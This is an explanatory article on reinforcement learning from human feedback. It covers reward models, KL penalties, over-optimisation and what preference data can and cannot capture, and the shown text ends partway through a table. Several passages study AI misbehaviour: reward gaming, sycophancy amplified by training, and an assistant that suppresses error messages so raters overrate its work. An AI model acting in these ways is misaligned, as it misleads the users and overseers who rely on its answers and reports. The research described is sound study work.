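# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a source of AI behaviour: what it shapes and what it cannot capture

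## How human feedback becomes model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and others have used it for their own language models. RLHF is one part of post-training, which covers all the training after a language model's first and usually much larger stage, when it learns only to predict the next piece of text.

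After that first stage, the model is called a base model, and it continues documents more readily than it answers questions. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about John McCain, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

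Both models had the fact but differed in the words they put around it. The comparison fairly illustrates post-training as a whole, but it is weak evidence about human feedback in particular, because Tülu 3 went through several kinds of post-training and the comparison does not separate their effects. Lambert attributes the habit of answering a question mainly to imitation of example answers, and the added warmth and polish to feedback.

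### The three stages

The standard method dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages, each using a different kind of data.

The process starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user submits). It then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with answers. The training objective is still to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, but every training document is now a request followed by a reply. Lambert gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" A fine-tuned model answers "Paris".

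Imitation trains the model, token by token, towards the one answer that somebody happened to write, and gives it no examples of what to avoid. Good answers are also hard work to write, and most people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one. So in the next stage, human raters ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produces several pieces of preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same request a rater chose. A ranking of four answers yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

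Those records train a reward model. This is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for an answer where it would otherwise output the next word. What ties the number to the raters' choices is a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

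$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts that a human rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is 73%. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 points and 95% for a gap of 3. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's score would change none of them, and a single score doesn't show whether an answer is good. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

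Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' choices. For each pair of answers, it minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is the score the model gives an answer. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does. The correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong in the second case, so the reward model changes most where it disagrees with the rater. Ouyang and colleagues tested such models by splitting the raters into five groups and training on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72% of the time and those of the left-out group 70% of the time. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have.

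Reinforcement learning is the last step. The fine-tuned model writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores replace human ratings throughout this step. Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer.

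Left to run freely, this process would find whatever the reward model scores highly, including things no rater would have liked. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (KL for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

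$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The fraction compares how probable the answer is under the model in training with how probable it was under the fine-tuned model at the start, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the difference is penalised. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, so making an answer a hundred times more likely would lower its score by only about 0.09 of a point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful. Once training pushes past that region, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

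Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It solves the same mathematical problem as RLHF more simply, and both are forms of preference optimisation.

### What the rater sees

The human feedback starts as ratings that people enter on a screen. In the screenshots that Ouyang and colleagues published, the request is to summarise a news article, and the answers describe research on parrots. The rater reads one answer at a time and gives it a mark from 1 to 7. The rater also answers yes/no questions about whether it fails to follow the instruction, would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, contains sexual or violent content, gives harmful advice, or expresses a moral judgement. The rater then sees all the answers together and sorts them into columns from best to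 worst, with ties welcome where two seem about equal.

Raters get written guidance along with the screen. In the version it published, OpenAI asks for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and explains each word with examples. An answer should not assume that "football" means American football, and it should correct the premise of a question that presupposes Hillary Clinton went to jail. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

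The reward model trains only on the raters' rankings. OpenAI used their yes/no answers, including whether a reply makes things up, for measurement and not as part of the reward. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so InstructGPT was trained under different priorities from those used to judge it. The raters had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. To save money, most comparisons were judged by only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as aligned to a particular group of paid workers and to the researchers who wrote the workers' instructions, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

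Anthropic organised the work differently for its own early assistant, with the same person acting as user and rater. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the model about anything they liked and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the training discarded the weakest preferences and, for the rest, used only which reply the worker had chosen. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often chose replies with web links that didn't work. When the researchers judged a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

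In both designs, people judge answers relative to each other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer may only be the clearest or least wrong of several wrong answers. The record of the comparison doesn't show whether the chosen answer was correct.

### From video clips to assistants

The method was developed on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. Comparisons covering less than 1% of the system's activity were enough for most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip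 from about an hour of human time. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts, using some 65,000 comparisons. In 2022 two laboratories extended it from single tasks to general assistance. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained on requests that customers had sent in, and their raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained on open-ended conversation and updated their models with new ratings roughly every week. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and said it had used the InstructGPT method, with slight changes to the data collection.

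### Human feedback in late 2026

Laboratories have added other sources of reward since that 2022 recipe, though much of the public discussion still attributes a chatbot's behaviour to the recipe alone. AI feedback uses a model instead of a human rater to judge answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and it may be specific to a single prompt. The grader is now usually a model. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Character training is post-training that targets a model's traits and manner rather than its skill at tasks, and it can use any of these signals.

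The mix of training signals has changed across the published recipes that Lambert collects. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then a short run of verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, relied mostly on verifiable rewards and added preference-based reward models only in the last stage, alongside more reasoning problems. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then have a final model learn from all of them; Kimi K3 has nine such teachers. Anyone trying to trace a habit of the finished model to one signal therefore has to consider that it may have come through a teacher.

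Developers of the leading closed models disclose little about how they use human feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that paid workers still do "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, but gives no proportions for the training signals used. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, lists synthetic data from earlier models, users' interactions with ChatGPT and other products, and material made with experienced professionals. It does not give the share of each or mention human feedback. Elsewhere, OpenAI attributes part of the same model's better alignment to improvements in its "grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people,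 models or automatic tests. Lambert, who has built several open models and follows the field closely, writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Developers still use human feedback, but nobody outside their laboratories can say how much of a current model's behaviour it accounts for. Most studies that isolate its effect are of older or open models, where researchers can see the data and rerun the training.

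### Three claims, and what would support them

The standard account of RLHF combines at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

One claim is that training on people's preferences shapes an assistant's tone, length, formatting and readiness to agree or refuse. Testing this requires two models with the same base and the same supervised fine-tuning, only one of which has gone through the feedback stage. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant is not enough, for the reason the 2006 example shows. Researchers also dispute how deep the shaping goes. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper LIMA, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from its first stage of training, and alignment mostly selects a format for talking to users. Lambert thinks this underrates post-training. He cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose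 average on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers changed little besides the post-training. That result counts against the hypothesis, but it cannot show that training on preferences caused the improvement, because it concerns post-training as a whole.

Another claim is that feedback misses expert and creative quality because raters cannot judge it. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, but a specialist's judgement of a proof or a novelist's judgement of a paragraph may be hard to get from a crowdworker. To support the claim, researchers would need a measure of quality that does not depend on the raters, such as specialists' verdicts or the later success of the work. They would then have to show that raters' choices depart from that measure and that a model trained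 on those choices inherits the error. If the specialists disagree with one another as much as ordinary raters do, it becomes hard to say what the raters are missing.

The claim that feedback determines collaboration, meaning how well people and models work together, is the most ambitious and the hardest to test. High ratings cannot settle it, because training aims to produce them. Testing it requires trials in which people do real tasks with models that differ in their feedback training, and researchers measure the finished work, the time it took or what the person learned. Even a clear effect would not show that feedback "determines" collaboration unless it were large compared with the effects of the model's underlying ability, the product's design and the user's skill.

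Evidence for any of these claims may also leave unclear whether the reward or human judgement caused a behaviour. One example is sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Raters may like to hear that they are right and choose accordingly, in which case the reward model has accurately learned their preference. Or they may have chosen accurate answers that mostly happened to be agreeable, and the reward model learned to treat agreeableness as a proxy for accuracy. The finished assistant might behave identically in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better guidance or different raters would help in the first case, while the second calls for a better reward model or a tighter KL penalty. A reward that comes from a test suite or another model can also produce a habit that no rater had the chance to approve.

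Researchers can partly separate raters' preferences from the reward model's quirks. They can look in the preference data for what raters chose when accuracy was equal, and they can ask new raters to judge the trained model's answers and see whether their ratings rise with the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues ran a version of this check without new raters. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised an assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, and the excess reflected quirks of that reward model that matched no preference in the other half of the data. Because both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, the check could not detect a taste that the whole pool shared, which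 would have raised both scores together. Finding such a taste would take judges from outside the pool.

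## What the mathematics of preference training implies

The last stage of RLHF, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact optimal solution that researchers can write down without training a model. The solution shows how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to behave in the preferred way almost every time, and several proofs about human feedback build on it. All of these proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, some of which don't hold in real training.

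### The best possible model under a KL penalty

Suppose developers could set the probability of every answer to a prompt by hand. Moving a little probability from answer A to answer B would help whenever B's reward minus its penalty was higher than A's. At the best solution no such move helps, so reward minus penalty must be the same for every answer the model can give:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \text{constant}.$$

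Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model, and the other symbols are as before. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof by calculus, and Lambert derives the same result by a longer route. Solving for the new probability gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out of any comparison between two answers:

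$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Training of this kind reweights answers that the starting model could already give. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so rarity matters more than impossibility. PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance will probably never come up and be rewarded. The model may still reach that answer gradually if there are intermediate answers that are each a little more likely and a little better rewarded.

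### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose an assistant can answer a question agreeably or bluntly, and raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 1, the odds after training are 1.5 to 1, so the model is agreeable 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the model is agreeable 98% of the time, even though raters still prefer the agreeable answer only 60% of the time.

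The starting model matters just as much. If only 1% of its answers are agreeable, the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 58 raises the agreeable share to about 37%. The table gives the share after training for several starting points and includes results for InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02.

| Agreeable share at the start | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
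| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.00015% | 0.006% | 99.8% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real training is unlikely to reach the ideal 99.8% and may fall far short of it, because it stops after a limited number of updates and would hardly ever sample the answer in question.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, attribute this mismatch between raters and model to a bias in the method, because it appears even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a preference of 51% to 49% produces a model that always gives the majority's answer, which they call preference collapse. With a penalty, the model inherits the starting model's bias. They propose also rewarding the model for spreading its probability across answers, in such a way that the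 optimal model reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. In their experiments on two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

Whether a model should reproduce the raters' proportions depends on whether the question is one of taste or fact, a distinction the formula doesn't make. If 60% of people would rather have coffee than tea, an assistant that suggests coffee 98% of the time serves the tea drinkers badly. But if 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, a model that gives it 98% of the time is better at sums than its raters.

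### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the model can take on any set of probabilities. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may be unable to match the ideal set. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with toy models that choose each token based only on the one before it. Across eight random starting models, training with a KL penalty raised the share of valid output towards 100%, but the variety of that output fell towards zero. Other models of the same kind would have been much closer to the ideal, though with far less valid output.

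The penalty is also lopsided. It directly penalises the model for writing answers that the starting model gave low probability, but not for dropping answers that the starting model gave high probability. Suppose a model puts all its probability on an answer that originally had a 10% chance. It has dropped the answers that made up the other 90%, but the KL divergence is only $\ln 10$, or 2.3, and at InstructGPT's $\beta$ the penalty is less than 0.05 of a point. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this in over-optimised training runs, where the model kept a few shortcuts, lost other ways of reasoning that would have generalised, and performed worse. In a stress test, raising $\beta$ to 1 made the penalty restrain every kind of change alike. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a narrower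 range of answers, and the KL penalty only works against it.

DPO relies on the same formula, turned round so that the reward is a function of the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

When this reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the $Z$ terms cancel, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. But its loss depends only on the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, lowering the rejected one more. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may be ones that no rater compared.

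### Over-optimisation

The reward in these formulas is an estimate of what raters want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against such an estimate before quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these reward models and tracked the score the gold model gave it. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising.

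They compared two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score $R$ follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

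The numbers $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and are unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. Roughly, $a$ describes how quickly the model improves at first and $b$ how quickly the improvement declines. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $a/b$, so the whole gain is lost at twice the best distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

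These formulas are empirical and do not follow from a theory. The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right near the start of training.

Ordinary noise in the reward model would not make the true reward fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues show that if the score were the true reward plus well-behaved random error, picking answers with higher scores would still raise the true reward, but by less than it raises the score. A fall therefore means that either the errors have an unusual distribution or the reward model is systematically wrong about the answers that optimisation finds.

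In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Lambert writes, however, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings. DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

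More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Letting the model move further from its starting point adds nothing to the achievable gain if there are too few comparisons, and it risks over-optimisation. Extra comparisons don't increase the gain if the model has to stay close to that starting point. When the number of comparisons is the limit, going from a thousand to a million would raise the gain by only about 41%. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, and that developers choose the pairs in advance. The formula fitted well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, even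 with a third of the labels flipped at random. For the smallest reward model, a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

Aouad and colleagues didn't train the language model; they selected or reweighted answers it had already written. Like Gao and colleagues, they also used a model in place of people, so neither study shows where the peak is for human preferences. The gold model's scores were treated as the truth, so if it scored flattery highly, more flattery would have registered as improvement.

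### What comparisons cannot reveal

Over-optimisation comes from an imperfect reward model, but some problems would remain with a perfect fit and unlimited data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the data omit something that affects raters' choices, such as who the rater was or what they were trying to achieve. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

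Suppose 80% of customers lose one point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to score leaving it out higher by $\ln 4$. At a $\beta$ of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would leave the grant out about a million times for every time it mentioned it.

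Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and comes first, although most raters like A best. Without C in the data, A wins. The reward therefore depends partly on which poor answers happened to be in the comparisons.

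The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any scores, and pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers. None of these conditions holds in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no method using only these comparisons can always recover which answer is best on average. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a similar proof about choosing the best model. The problem is less serious when people's differences amount to similar random noise on every answer, because the ranking then matches average usefulness. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because one answer matters enormously to a few people.

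Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in Anthropic's public preference data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data gave the harmful answer the higher score on 4% of these prompts. One trained on both sets, with no record of which aim each rater had, did so on 25%.

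In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the worst-case loss from mixing different users' preferences, assuming each user chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula. They measure it as the ratio of the best possible model's average usefulness to that of the model RLHF produces. Under a KL limit, this ratio can grow exponentially with how consistently users choose what suits them, because someone who always picks the better answer doesn't reveal how much better it is, whereas someone who wavers over close calls does. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for answers no rival can beat on average, has a much smaller worst-case ratio, but some loss is still unavoidable. These results don't tell us how large the loss is for a typical group of users.

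Raters may also lack facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. One installation may fail, and the assistant can run it with a command that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing for that installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, missing output looks better than an error, and training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. If the rater is too suspicious of missing output, the assistant instead learns to print long logs that nobody wants.

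Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best, the trained model must lead the rater to overrate its work more than the best model would, sacrifice some real quality to avoid being underrated, or do both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters choose according to fixed beliefs about what the log means. It does not require the model to intend to deceive anyone. A rater who knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled, but no real rater meets those conditions. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often chose replies with broken web links, may have been judging on appearances in much this way.

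Correcting for the rater's limited view helps only sometimes. In a few tiny simulated tasks, a corrected method found the best behaviour in three of four cases, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the rater would judge the difference.

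### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the formula for the optimum to prompts in which the user believes something false. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the answers that correct the user. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

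$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Sycophancy rises when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If the starting model never accepts the false claim, $p$ stays at zero. When the penalty is strong, the change in $p$ is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, divided by $\beta$. For the 60% example with $\beta$ at 1, this gives a rise of 10 percentage points, which matches the exact answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is too weak for the approximation, which gives an impossible rise of 101 points.

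Strengthening training by lowering $\beta$ can even turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the remaining 1% score 2. Agreement scores lower on average, and at a $\beta$ of 1 training makes it rarer. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the few high-scoring answers dominate and the model becomes almost entirely sycophantic, the opposite of what a developer would expect from the average scores alone.

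The bias toward agreement can come from the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices exactly, the average reward favours agreement if and only if their average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are above zero. If the formula is only roughly right, the raters' bias has to be larger than the error in the fit. Checking that raters agree with one another won't catch a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out for the effects of common working conditions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people who hold a false belief may reward answers that share it. Anthropic's early raters wrote their own prompts and OpenAI's mostly did not, but nobody has tested this by comparing the two designs.

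To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, selecting the highest-scoring answer from larger samples increased sycophancy, while on the others it reduced it. This supports the predicted direction, but the researchers had instructed the model to agree or correct, and its answers may differ from those it would write without such instructions.

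Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. In the 60% example, the amount is $\ln 1.5$, which equals the raters' lean. To apply the correction, developers would need to reliably detect false claims and agreement with them, including agreement by tone or selective framing. Shapira and colleagues don't test the correction in training, and they assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum.

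The theory takes the raters' bias towards agreement as given, so its size has to be measured. The theorem also covers only the share of answers that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examines 13 base and post-trained checkpoints, separates how far a user's claim shifts a model's answer from how strongly the model favoured that answer initially. Post-training changed the initial preference far more than the effect of the user's claim. A model may therefore give in to users more or less often after training, even though their opinions influence it about as strongly as before.

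## What raters and reward models turn out to prefer

Raters in the main public preference datasets favour direct, well-formatted answers and, to a lesser extent, long ones. They also favour answers that agree with the user, but this preference is weak overall and varies with the raters and their instructions. Researchers need to know how consistent the ratings are before they look for such preferences.

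### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among the raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts. When the researchers compared summaries themselves, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs they had discussed. Some disagreement therefore comes from close calls, and some seems to disappear once people agree on what they are looking for. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among its own raters and compares this with a range of 60–75%.

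Selecting raters carefully doesn't guarantee that they will agree more often. Ouyang and colleagues screened the people who produced InstructGPT's training data, then hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened ones.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any reward model can predict a single rater's choice. Suppose that in every pair, 84% of raters prefer the same answer. Two random raters would then agree 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), and a perfect reward model, which always predicts the majority's choice, would be right 84% of the time. Now suppose that everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and that raters split evenly on the rest. Agreement is still 73%, but the best possible accuracy is also only 73%. For other mixtures of easy and hard pairs with 73% agreement,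 the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward model was right 72% of the time, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether it was almost perfect or about 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

Collecting several ratings for each pair reduces the noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a set of ratings of conversations with 21 language models, and finds one rater who gave near-identical greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. It classes such scores as "non-attitudes" and distinguishes them from preferences that raters construct on the spot from whatever criterion catches their attention, but a reward model trains on both in the same way.

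### How an audit works

Most audits start from a feature that somebody already suspects, such as length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived features from seven preference datasets. For each dataset they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Using about four features per pair, the method achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance at predicting the preferred answer. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results concern taste and judgement.

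An audit can find preferences only for features that differ between the answers. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, the ratings can't show whether raters prefer formality. PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset introduced by *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM took answers from many models, and its ratings mostly reveal preferences about tone and refusal. Community Alignment had one model write four answers expressing diverse values, so its ratings reveal more about preferences for content.

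The reason for a preference may also be unclear. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including where it is relevant.

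A preference in the ratings does not prove that the finished assistant has the same preference. The reward model may fail to learn the preference or may exaggerate it, the KL penalty may limit its effect, and later training on other signals may reverse it. Testing the reward model directly can reveal its errors, but not the effects of the KL penalty or later training.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers win slightly more often than shorter ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three datasets, of which only WebGPT, a set of long answers to open-ended questions, used human raters. The researchers then trained a reward model on each dataset, generated eight answers to the same prompt, and calculated the correlation between length and reward, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also tried balancing the data by discarding pairs until longer answers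 won no more often than shorter ones.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | Longer answer wins | Length–reward correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | Prompts designed to produce a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

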